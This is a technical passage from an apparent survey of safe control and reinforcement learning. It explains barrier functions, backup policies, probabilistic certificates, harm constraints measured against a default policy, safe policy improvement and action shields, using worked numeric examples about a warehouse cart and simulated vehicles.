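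| α | Lowest h allowed after 0.5 s | Coasting (h = 5) | Least braking that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | passes | none |
| 0.5 | 5 | passes | none |
| 0.3 | 7 | fails | 1.85 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 9 | fails | 3.89 m/s² |

The last column shows what the correction does if the learned policy proposes coasting. With α at 0.3, the car brakes gently at 1.85 metres per second squared. With α at 1, it may coast for a second and then has to brake as hard as it can. A smaller α therefore makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

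Coasting is zero input, and the rule treats it like any other input. The rule allows coasting at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.3, without comparing braking with what would happen if the car coasted. A barrier condition is absolute, like a cap on p_a, but it is measured in metres of spare room instead of probability.

The rule also fails in the same situation, when the car can no longer stop in time. Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, so h = −2. With α = 0.3, the rule requires h to rise to −1.4. Full braking only holds h at −2, so no input satisfies the rule. Braking still matters, though, because it reduces the impact speed from 10 to about 4.5 metres per second.

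### Comparing barrier values with a default

The simplest way to make the rule relative is to replace the fixed limit with the value that the default would produce:

h(next, after a) ≥ h(next, after the default) + m.

The margin m is in metres here. At 8 metres from the wall, coasting for half a second gives h = −7 and full braking gives h = −2, so braking passes easily. But coasting always passes when it is the default and m is zero, so the car may coast at 20 metres, again at 15 metres, and so on until it hits the wall. The comparison drops the requirement that h stay at or above zero, which the proof of safety depended on. A designer can use both conditions by applying the ordinary barrier rule when some input satisfies it and the comparison when none does.

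More seriously, the order of barrier values need not match the order of violation probabilities. Suppose the car's maximum braking is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, and the designer uses the average, 5, in h. The table shows two states from which the car brakes as hard as it can.

| Distance | Speed | h | Braking needed to stop in time | Probability of hitting the wall |
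|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 | 4.17 m/s² | 0.083 |
| 4 m | 5 m/s | 1.5 | 3.13 m/s² | 0 |

The faster car has more spare room, but it is the only one that might crash. An error in the braking figure changes the stopping distance in proportion to the square of the speed, so half a metre of extra room does not make up for twice the speed. A designer could find a barrier function that ranks these two states correctly, but the definition of a barrier function doesn't require this. It concerns only which side of zero h is on and how fast h falls, so a function can satisfy it and still rank safe states misleadingly.

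### Barriers built from a backup policy

Someone also has to find h. The distance to the wall doesn't work for the car, though it is the obvious choice. With α = 0.5, the car may coast from 20 metres to 15, then to 10, then to 5. The next step must leave at least 2.5 metres, but even full braking leaves the car 0.6 metres from the wall and still moving at 7.5 metres per second. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) makes the general point that an arbitrary safety function may fail the barrier condition, especially when the machine's inputs have limits.

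A *backup control barrier function* avoids the problem by simulation. The designer chooses a backup policy, here full braking, and a *backup set* of safe states that the system never leaves under this policy, here the states in which the car is stopped short of the wall. At each step the software simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. The current state counts as safe if the simulated car avoids the wall throughout and ends in the backup set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the two constraints on the chosen input that keep every point of the simulated trajectory within the permitted states and its endpoint in the backup set.

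From 20 metres and 10 metres per second, the simulated car stops after two seconds with 10 metres to spare. The formula gives the same value for h, so the simulation would have produced the right barrier without anyone deriving it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that with no simulated time, only the backup set itself counts as safe, and that a longer simulation enlarges the safe set. A one-second simulation could certify only speeds up to 5 metres per second, however far away the wall was.

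The main benefit is that the backup policy always supplies an acceptable input while the system is in the safe set. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) emphasise this guarantee in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* and report that, with a good backup policy, the safe set comes close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. The construction depends on an accurate model, and later versions such as *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) address uncertain dynamics. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* uses a certificate for a simple baseline controller to decide when that controller must take over from an advanced one.

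A backup policy resembles a default, but the usual rule is still absolute. An action passes only if the backup policy would succeed after it, so an action that merely improves on a failing backup does not pass. Setting α to zero makes the rule relative. Let r be the smallest clearance in the simulated braking, counted as negative if the car would need more room than it has. The rule is then r(next) ≥ r(now), so an action must leave the backup policy with at least as much clearance as if it had taken over immediately. At 8 metres from the wall r is −2, and full braking passes because it keeps r at −2. But full braking is also the only action that passes at 20 metres, so the car could never approach the wall at speed. A relative rule with a cautious default is as restrictive here as it was for the cart in state B.

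### A barrier that bounds a probability

The conditions of Prajna and Jadbabaie protect against every disturbance within known limits. Gaussian noise has no limits, so usually no function can satisfy the conditions when it is present. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) extended the method to random systems by computing an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

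For a system that moves in steps, the designer needs a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. In every safe state, it may grow by at most c per step on average:

E[B(next)] ≤ B(now) + c.

The violation probability over T steps from a starting state x₀ is then at most B(x₀) + cT. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) states the same result on a different scale. There, B is at most 1 at the start and at least λ at unsafe states, so the violation probability is at most (1 + cT)/λ.

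The proof is by induction, like the earlier one for slack. Let V_k(x) be the probability of a violation from state x with k steps left, with V_k(x) = 1 if x is unsafe. We claim that V_k(x) ≤ B(x) + kc.

- **No steps left.** V_0 is 1 at unsafe states, where B is at least 1, and 0 elsewhere, where B is at least 0.
- **From k − 1 steps to k.** At an unsafe state V_k is 1, and B is already at least 1. At a safe state, V_k(x) = E[V_{k−1}(next)] ≤ E[B(next)] + (k − 1)c ≤ B(x) + kc.

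Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, prove a more general version in the same way. In one of their examples, a number starts near 0 and changes at each of 20 steps by random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The safe range is −1 to 1. The number could represent how far, in metres, a cart has drifted sideways in an aisle with a shelf one metre away on each side.

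The function B(x) = x² works because it is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe range, and has an average of x² + 0.01 after one step, so c = 0.01. From the middle of the aisle, the violation probability over 20 steps is at most 0 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. From 10 centimetres off centre, it is at most 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. After 100 steps the bound reaches 1 and gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1.

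The controller permits an action only if the average value of B after it is at most B(now) + c. A policy that always takes a permitted action has a violation probability of at most B(x₀) + cT. Like the car's barrier, this condition is absolute, meaning that it doesn't compare the action with taking no action.

### Why two upper bounds are not enough for a comparison

B now bounds a probability, but permitting an action whenever its bound is lower than the default's can be unsafe, because a bound can be far above the true probability. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a number starts at −0.9, and each of 50 steps multiplies it by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. The safe range is again from −1 to 1. With B(x) = x², the average of B falls at every step, so c = 0 and the bound is 0.81. They found by exhaustive computation that the exact violation probability is 0.2321.

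Suppose the default leads to this situation, and the alternative action is a single gamble with a violation probability of 0.5. A barrier for the gamble can give a value of exactly 0.5. The gamble then has a lower barrier value than the default but more than twice the risk.

A valid comparison needs an upper bound on p_a and a lower bound on p_0. Chen and colleagues note that their approach can also give an upper bound on the probability of staying safe, which is equivalent to a lower bound on the violation probability. One way to get this bound is to find a function D that is at most 0 at safe states and at most 1 − gT at unsafe ones, and that grows by at least g per step on average from every safe state. The same induction, with the inequalities reversed, shows that the violation probability is at least D(x₀) + gT.

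For example, suppose the cart has a 2 per cent chance of a violation at each of ten steps under the default policy. The exact probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.183. Taking B = 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones gives c = 0.02 and an upper bound of 0.20. Taking D = 0 at safe states and 0.833 at unsafe ones gives g = 0.0167 and a lower bound of 0.167. If braking to a halt has an upper bound of 0.05, it passes the relative condition with any margin up to 0.167 − 0.05 = 0.117, whatever the exact probabilities are.

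The gap between the bounds is a problem when the action lasts only one step and the default then resumes. Even if that step carries no risk, the remaining nine have an upper bound of 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. This is above 0.167, so the safe step fails the test. Its true advantage is only 0.017, about half the width of the gap. Comparing bounds therefore works better for decisions about whole manoeuvres than for checking every step.

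### A condition on the long-term probability itself

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, avoid the mismatch between barrier values and probabilities by using the probability as the barrier. Let F(x) be the probability that the system stays safe for a set time if a fixed controller, which they call the nominal controller, runs from state x onwards. They require every input to satisfy

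expected rate of change of F ≥ −α · (F − (1 − ε)),

where ε is the tolerated violation probability and α is a positive constant. F may fall while it is above 1 − ε, but more slowly as it gets closer, and below 1 − ε it has to rise.

The proof resembles the one for a barrier certificate, but it tracks the average of F over all the ways the run might have gone. If that average falls to 1 − ε, the average of the right-hand side is zero, so the average of F cannot be falling. An average that starts above 1 − ε therefore never drops below it. The controller only has to examine the immediate future, because F already includes the longer term. The hard part is computing F beforehand. Wang and colleagues do this by simulation or dynamic programming, both of which require a model.

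The theorem assumes that the controller can always satisfy the condition, but with random noise it can't. Once the system is outside the safe region, F is zero at the current state and all neighbouring states, so no input can make F start to rise, even though the condition requires it to. The guarantee therefore excludes runs that reach such a state, which are the ones that raise safety concerns.

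In the first simulated system, a number x starts at 3 and has to stay above 1, while noise disturbs it and the nominal controller pushes it towards the unsafe region. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and estimated F from 10,000 simulated trajectories at a time. They compared the new condition with three existing methods that apply a condition to the barrier function x − 1. One limits the function's average rate of change, one requires the barrier condition to hold with high probability over the next instant, and one limits the average over the worst outcomes. Each controller always took the riskiest input that its condition allowed. The new condition kept the average of F close to 0.9, and none of the others kept it high. The new condition also kept the system safe most often when each method overrode the nominal input only if that input failed the method's test.

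In the second system, the input has no effect below x = 1.5, and the state drifts down past 1 into the unsafe region. The new condition kept the average of F at about 0.8, while the other three ended at zero. This comparison is somewhat unfair to barrier functions, because the function x − 1 treats 1.2 as safe even though no input can keep the system out of the unsafe region from there. Using the distance to the wall for the car is the same mistake. A barrier with its boundary at 1.5 would have been a stronger baseline. The average of 0.8 is also below the 0.9 that the theorem guarantees for the listed ε. Wang and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but a likely cause is that no input satisfies the condition below 1.5.

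Another test of the method used reinforcement learning in a small world with positions from 0 to 10, where higher positions earn more reward. The safety filter reduced to stepping back whenever the position exceeds 5, and the learned policy collected what reward it could within that limit. The result shows that training can proceed with a filter in place, but a rule this simple hardly tests the condition on F.

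### The same condition in relative form

The condition on F becomes relative if the nominal controller is the default policy. Wang and colleagues do not present it this way, though they do require that F come from a policy that training leaves unchanged, and a fixed default qualifies. Suppose the system moves in steps towards a fixed end time. F is then 1 − p_0, and its average after action a is 1 − p_a, where p_a assumes that the default follows. Substituting these into the step-by-step version of the condition gives

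p_a ≤ (1 − α) · p_0 + α · ε.

The limit is a weighted average of the default's risk and a fixed cap. Setting α = 0 gives the basic relative condition, and setting α = 1 gives an absolute condition. The table applies the weighted condition to the cart with ε = 0.01, assuming that the cart's figures stay the same when coasting follows each action.

| α | Limit in state A | Passes in A | Limit in state B | Passes in B |
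|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Coast, brake, swerve | 0.001 | Coast |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | Brake | 0.0055 | Coast, brake |
| 1 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 | Coast, brake, swerve |

With α = 0.5, the cart must brake in state A and may brake at its delivery point in state B, which neither original condition achieved. The condition is equivalent to using a margin of m = α · (p_0 − ε). This margin is positive when the default's risk p_0 exceeds ε and negative, which allows some slack, when p_0 is below ε. A fixed margin would keep the cart from acting whenever p_0 is small, but this one does not. If α is above about 0.79, however, no action passes in state A, so the system still needs a fallback rule.

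The extra risk from this slack accumulates by up to αε per step, so a designer has to choose α and ε with the number of steps in a run in mind or also give the system a risk budget.

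## Training a policy under the condition

The conditions described so far test an action that a policy has already proposed. A designer can also train the policy to meet the condition, so that a later check rarely has to override its actions. In 2024, Vaskov and colleagues trained simulated vehicles under three versions of a relative condition. To their knowledge, this was the first use of counterfactual harm in constrained reinforcement learning.

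### Three constraints relative to a default policy

Let g(s) be a number that is positive when state s breaks the safety constraint, and larger for worse violations. For the cart, g could be the number of metres by which it comes too close to a shelf, and negative when it has room to spare. Let G_π and G_μ be the highest values that g reaches in a run under the learned policy π and the default policy μ, with a discount factor that makes later values count for less. If g is instead 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average of G without discounting is the probability of a violation.

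The weakest constraint compares two averages over all starting states:

E[G_π] ≤ E[max(0, G_μ)].

The maximum clips every safe run of the default to zero, however much room the default left, so the learned policy does not have to leave as much room. An unsafe policy can still meet this constraint, as with the cart that brakes in state A and swerves needlessly in state B. Vaskov and colleagues add that averaging over only the worst runs would not help, because a policy can make the same trade among those runs.

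The next constraint makes the comparison at each state s that the learned policy visits:

C(s) = E[G_π | s] − max(0, E[G_μ | s]).

Vaskov and colleagues call C the *clipped conditional average treatment effect*, after a statistical term for the average difference that an intervention makes in cases of a given kind. The largest discounted value of C in a run must be at most zero on average. Suppose the default keeps the cart 50 centimetres clear of the limit and the learned policy keeps it 20 centimetres clear. Without clipping, C would be −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the learned policy would fail even though neither policy breaks the constraint. With clipping, C is −0.2, and the learned policy passes.

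This constraint stops the cart from trading state A against state B, but it still averages over the disturbances within a state. In state C, where braking and coasting each have a violation probability of 0.10, braking passes even if it causes a collision on every patch of floor where it fails. The third constraint uses harm:

H(s) = E[max(0, G_π − max(0, G′_μ))].

G′_μ is the result of following the default from s under the disturbances that the learned policy met. If these are not fully known, G′_μ is an average over the disturbances consistent with what happened. The inner maximum works as before. The outer maximum sets H to zero wherever the learned policy did better than the default, so a rescue on one patch of floor cannot cancel a collision on another. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes the same cancellation between training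 episodes. A policy that alternates between exceeding its cost limit and staying below it can show a total violation of zero, unless the designer adds up only the positive violations.

The largest discounted H in a run must average zero, so the policy may never do harm. Taken literally, this has the same drawback as any strict limit on the harm rate. It forbids braking in state A if braking fails on even one patch where coasting would have been safe, whereas the treatment-effect constraint would still allow braking.

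Both state-by-state constraints compare continuing the learned policy with switching to the default now, with no fixed time horizon. Once the cart can no longer stop, this comparison shows no harm, as with the vase already in mid-air. But the constraint uses the largest value in the run, so it also counts the earlier comparison, made when the default could still have stopped the cart.

### The training algorithm

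The algorithm for the harm constraint repeats five steps:

1. **Roll out the learned policy.** Thousands of simulated vehicles each take 24 steps under the current policy. The program stores their states, actions, rewards and values of g.
2. **Replay the default.** From each state visited, the simulator runs the default for N steps with the disturbances that the learned policy met. N was 5 for one vehicle and 4 for the other.
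3. **Estimate the remainder.** A neural network V, trained alongside the policy, predicts the worst discounted violation if the default continues after the replay.
4. **Compute the harm.** The program estimates the learned policy's own worst violation in the same way, subtracts the default's with both clipping steps, and keeps the largest discounted harm from each state onwards.
5. **Update.** The program adjusts the policy, the networks and the Lagrange multiplier, and then starts again with the new policy.

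The third step works backwards along the replay from its last state, where the estimate is V alone. At each earlier state s it uses

V̂(s) = max(g(s), γ · [ν · V̂(next) + (1 − ν) · V(next)]),

where γ is the discount factor and ν is a weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1. V̂ carries information about the actual disturbances, while V averages over all the disturbances that might occur. A high ν therefore compares the two policies under nearly the same circumstances, and a low ν brings the comparison closer to one of averages.

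The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. It makes an action more likely when the reward, minus a multiplier λ times the harm, is higher than predicted. In ordinary constrained training λ can fall back to zero, which means the limit does not restrict the best policy, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. But harm here is never negative, so the standard update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged.

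In principle the penalty can stop rising, because the default policy always meets the constraint. In practice, a learned policy that picks its acceleration at random around a mean will keep doing a little harm, so the penalty will keep growing. Vaskov and colleagues also sped up the multiplier's updates as training went on. Where performance worsened towards the end, they returned to the saved policy with the fewest violations. *CSPO* (2026) notes that standard multiplier updates can also overshoot and oscillate where the cost changes steeply, and scales each correction by that steepness.

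### The rover and the tractor-trailer

Vaskov and colleagues tested the constraints on a simulated rover and a simulated tractor-trailer. The rover has to drive round a U-shaped corridor to a goal, with noisy sensors and controls and a ground friction coefficient anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0. Its default is again to brake and steer towards the middle. The tractor-trailer has to park among obstacles without knowing the trailer's wheelbase. Its default is to brake as hard as possible and hold the wheel angle. For the tractor-trailer, g also grows with the square of the speed at impact, so faster collisions count as worse.

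They started 20,000 vehicles in each world from random states and ran the learned policy and the default from each start under the same disturbances. The default failed to prevent a violation from half of the rover's starts and 22 per cent of the tractor-trailer's. *Recall* is the share of starts safe under the default that are also safe under the learned policy. The *discovery rate* counts starts where the learned policy stays safe and the default doesn't. Recall falls as the "harmed" group in the earlier table grows, and the discovery rate rises with the "rescued" group. Researchers can sort runs into these groups in a simulator that can repeat its disturbances, but not in a real trial.

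In the next table, "success" is the probability of reaching the goal safely from a start where the default is safe, and "harm" is the probability that a run involves harm. The yes/no versions count violations or harm regardless of size. The fixed limits are absolute constraints, and the vehicles trained under them began every run at rest.

| Constraint in training | Rover: recall | Success | Harm | Tractor-trailer: recall | Success | Harm |
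|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Fixed limit, yes/no | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Average, yes/no | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Treatment effect | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Treatment effect, yes/no | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
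| Harm | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Harm, yes/no | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

The gap is widest on the tractor-trailer, where replacing the average constraint with the harm constraint raised recall from 0.80 to 0.94 and cut the probability of harm from 0.23 to 0.11. Since 78 per cent of starts were safe under the default, a recall of 0.94 means that about 5 per cent of all runs ended in a violation that the default would have avoided. The probability of harm is higher than that because it also includes runs in which the learned policy made an unavoidable collision worse.

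The yes/no version of harm did best on all of these measures on the rover, but on the tractor-trailer it did worse than the version that measures the size of the harm. Vaskov and colleagues attribute this to the speed term in g. When a collision is unavoidable, the tractor does no harm only if it brakes at exactly the maximum, which a randomised policy rarely does. The yes/no version penalises a tiny shortfall in braking as heavily as a large one. The rover can usually avoid harm by steering towards the centre line.

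Comparing 0.80 with 0.94 overstates the case for harm constraints because it uses the weakest competitor. The yes/no version of the average constraint reached a recall of 0.93 on the same vehicle, and on the rover the plain average constraint matched the plain harm constraint on recall and success. The best fixed limit also matched the harm constraint's recall on the tractor-trailer, though it led to harm more often (0.16 against 0.11) and to more severe collisions. That last difference is the best evidence for the harm constraint. The vehicles trained under fixed limits had never practised from states where a collision was already unavoidable, and the harm constraint allows such practice.

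The measures also favour the harm constraint, since they score every policy against the default that the constrained policy was trained to match. The tables give one figure per method, so they do not show how much the small differences between methods would change if training were repeated.

The discovery rate was 0.01 to 0.03 for the rover and 0.06 to 0.09 for the tractor-trailer. The tractor-trailer's rate was higher partly because its default was poor. It only brakes, and a driver can sometimes avoid a collision by steering. Comparing the policy with this default did not stop it from finding better manoeuvres.

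### What the method needs, and what has followed

Replaying the default requires a simulator that can repeat the same disturbances, which Vaskov and colleagues had because they wrote the simulation. They designed the defaults by hand and trained one vehicle at a time, so nothing in the environment reacted to the vehicle. The extra computation lengthened training by 5 per cent for the rover and 25 per cent for the tractor-trailer, and would lengthen it more with a slower simulator or a longer replay. Vaskov and colleagues did not compare their policies with shields.

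Li and colleagues' harm penalty, published two years later, learns from records without a simulator, but it uses an assumed correlation in place of the replayed disturbances. *Look Back* (2026) suggests another way to avoid a hand-written simulator, which is to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows an action, to predict what would have happened under a different action with the same noise. In a simple test problem, the model replaced three of every four trials in the real environment. It became easier to learn, relative to an ordinary world model, as the noise increased. The experiments concern earning reward rather than avoiding harm, and an error in the model would directly affect the estimated harm.

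*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) handles unavoidable violations without any default, which avoids the problem of a bad one. Its method learns from records which states still allow a safe continuation, maximises reward in those, and minimises the size of future violations in the others. But the learned classification can be wrong, and the method then applies the wrong objective to the misclassified states.

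### Replacing a policy already in use

Research on *safe policy improvement* covers cases where a warehouse may have no simulator, only records of how its old controller performed. The default is to keep the current policy and replace it only if the records show, with high confidence, that a new one is good enough. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a lowest acceptable performance ρ₋ and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below ρ₋ with probability at most δ.

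Performance here means average reward per run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a run scores 1 when it stays safe and 0 when it doesn't, performance is one minus the violation probability. Setting ρ₋ to 1 − p_0 + m then gives the relative condition with margin m for the policy as a whole. The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Split the records.** One fifth of the recorded runs serve to choose a candidate policy and four fifths to test it.
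2. **Choose one candidate.** Among the policies that it predicts will pass the test, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted performance.
3. **Reweight the test runs.** It multiplies the score of each run by the *importance weight*, which is the probability of the run's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The average of these weighted scores is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance.
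4. **Compute a lower bound.** With a t-test, the bound is X̄ − t · σ/√n, where X̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the n weighted scores and t depends on δ.
5. **Decide.** If the bound is at least ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays.

The split is there because testing several candidates on the same data would give each a chance to pass by luck. With two candidates, the error rate could already reach 2δ.

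Suppose that in state A the old controller brakes or coasts with equal probability, which gives a violation probability of 0.125. The candidate brakes with probability 0.9, which would lower the violation probability to 0.065. A recorded run with braking then has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one with coasting has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on the candidate's probability of a safe run is typically about 0.887. This is above the required 0.875, so the candidate replaces the old controller. With 500 runs, the bound is typically about 0.867, which is too low, so the old controller stays in use even though its violation probability is nearly twice the candidate's.

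Longer runs make this much worse because the weights multiply. If the cart makes ten such decisions and brakes each time, that run's weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, so a few runs dominate the average.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality assumes nothing false about the distribution of the scores, but gives a very conservative bound. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data. They call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee rests on a reasonable but false assumption like these. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the concentration inequality produced an improvement from 900 recorded runs. The bootstrap, combined with an incremental version of the algorithm, could do so from as few as 50. Across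 Mountain Car, a small gridworld and a marketing task based on real company data, every method accepted bad policies in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases, against the 5 per cent allowed.

Those low error rates may not hold for a test on violations. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the t-test to compute an upper bound on a safety cost. Importance weights usually have a few very large values that a small sample misses, so the average comes out too low. This error makes a lower bound on reward more cautious, but it also makes an upper bound on cost too low, so a dangerous policy looks safe.

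The chance of error also accumulates when the procedure is repeated. Thomas and colleagues first wrote that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. Ten rounds at δ = 0.05 therefore allow up to a 50% chance of accepting a bad policy, and an owner who wants to limit it to 5% has to use δ = 0.005 in each round. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) repeats this kind of test for a self-driving policy, with the current policy as the new baseline each time.

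The performance of the old policy is also an estimate, and δ does not cover an error in ρ₋. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the lower bound on the difference in performance between the two policies. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its method wrongly accepted a new policy at most 5 per cent of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to choosing how many candidate answers a language model generates before the best one is picked. The method keeps the default of a single answer unless the lower bound on the improvement is positive. The paper calls this a "no-harm guarantee", but the proof covers only the limit as the sample size grows to infinity.

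All these tests compare averages over the starting states, so they provide a confidence level for only the weakest of Vaskov and colleagues' three constraints.

### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents an algorithm that chooses between the old and new policies separately in each state. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action as often as the old one did and may shift only the remaining probability. Suppose that in some state the old policy brakes 50 per cent of the time, coasts 40 per cent and swerves 10 per cent, and the records contain too few swerves. The new policy still swerves 10 per cent of the time and gives the other 90 per cent to whichever of braking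 and coasting has the higher estimated value.

It seems odd to make a cart keep swerving because the effects of swerving are unknown. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take rare actions less often than the old policy, but never more often. The proof does not apply to this variant, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original.

The proof says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the old one by at most a slack ζ, which shrinks as the threshold rises. The threshold needed for a useful ζ is enormous. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result under which every action in every state needs at least

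8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ)

appearances in the data, where V is the largest possible total reward and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, that is about 8 million appearances of each action in each state. Anyone who uses the method in practice picks a much smaller threshold and relies on experiments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed for a guarantee as substantial. At least the requirement does not explode with the length of a run, whereas the data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with it.

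Most of this theory covers small environments and fixed datasets. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends it to neural networks that learn while acting, by keeping each new policy close to the current one. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or beat standard methods. The baseline is the latest policy rather than the original practice, so the guarantee is steady improvement from one policy to the next.

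### Staying near the default while learning

A policy that learns while in use has to try actions whose results it does not know. *Conservative exploration* limits how much reward these trials may lose relative to the default. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) requires the expected total reward of the policies used so far to be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned in the same time, where α is the fraction of the default's reward that may be lost.

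Before each period of learning, the algorithm picks the policy that looks best under an optimistic reading of the data. It then adds up pessimistic estimates of the reward from every policy it has used so far and from the proposed one. If the total meets the requirement, it follows the proposed policy for that period, and otherwise it follows the default. With high probability, the requirement holds at every step. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the algorithm never broke the requirement during the first 15,000 steps, while the same algorithm without the check often did when α was small.

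Simpler versions of the condition, for problems where the state does not change, check one action at a time. That would not be enough here, because an action can look harmless but lead to a state from which even the default does badly. Garcelon and colleagues point out that returning to the default may then fail to make up the loss.

This kind of requirement suits money better than safety, because the system can use a surplus from earlier episodes to offset a bad one. Suppose a shift scores 1 if the cart avoids a violation, the old controller does so in 90 per cent of shifts, and α is 0.05. After 19 shifts under the old controller, the expected score is 17.1, and the requirement for 20 shifts is 0.95 × 20 × 0.9, which is also 17.1. In the twentieth shift, the cart may therefore follow a policy that is certain to cause a collision. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning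 under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the limit to every episode separately, which makes it the more suitable version for a safety constraint. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the cumulative check to continuous problems without a model of the environment, using importance weights on the data that the learner collects.

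*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much such caution increases regret in a simpler setting, where a learner repeatedly offers two options and observes which one a user prefers. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. One conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unrestricted counterpart, and another had 2.69 times. Always staying with the default led to 3.5 times the regret of the first conservative algorithm and 2.47 times that of the second.

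## Checking each action during operation

Training rarely removes every unsafe action. The best of Vaskov and colleagues' rovers still did harm in 2 per cent of its runs. A shield can catch some of the remaining unsafe actions by checking each one just before the machine carries it out. For a relative condition, the check has four steps:

1. **Predict the default.** The software estimates p_0 in the current state, either by simulating the default action or with a function learned beforehand.
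2. **Predict the proposed action.** It estimates p_a in the same way, with the same assumption about what the system does afterwards.
3. **Compare.** It tests whether p_a ≤ p_0 − m.
4. **Execute or replace.** If the action passes, the machine carries it out. If not, the machine does something else, usually the default.

Some working systems skip the second step. They act whenever the default looks dangerous, without checking that the action is any better.

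### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

With *masking*, the shield tests every available action and removes those that fail, and the policy chooses among the rest. With *replacement*, the policy can choose any action, and the shield substitutes another if the chosen one fails the test. Replacement needs only one test per decision, but the designer has to choose the substitute.

Suppose that in state A the learned policy coasts 30 per cent of the time, brakes 20 per cent and swerves 50 per cent. Coasting is the default, so the shield always permits it. With a margin of 0.10, braking passes the shield's check and swerving fails.

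| Treatment of swerving | Coast | Brake | Swerve | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Masking | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Replacement with coasting | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Replacement with braking | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.095 |

Two of the three shields make the cart less safe than having no shield. Swerving has a violation probability of 0.12, which is lower than coasting's 0.20 but not by the required margin, so the shield often replaces it with a less safe action. A margin protects against errors in the estimates, but if the estimates are correct, it reduces safety unless the substitute is at least as safe as the blocked action.

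*Projection* picks the passing action closest to the proposed one, as barrier-based filters do. It suits actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle. Under a relative condition, the permitted actions may form separate groups. If a pallet stands straight ahead, steering 20 degrees to either side may pass while everything in between fails. A proposal of 1 degree left then becomes 20 degrees left, and 1 degree right becomes 20 degrees right. Slight noise in the proposals could make the cart switch sides repeatedly.

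### Advantage-based intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, put a relative condition at the centre of a training method called SAILR. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated violation probability if the system takes action a in state s and then follows a backup policy μ. Let Q(s, μ) be the estimate if the backup policy also chooses the first action. The shield blocks the action and hands control to the backup when

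Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η.

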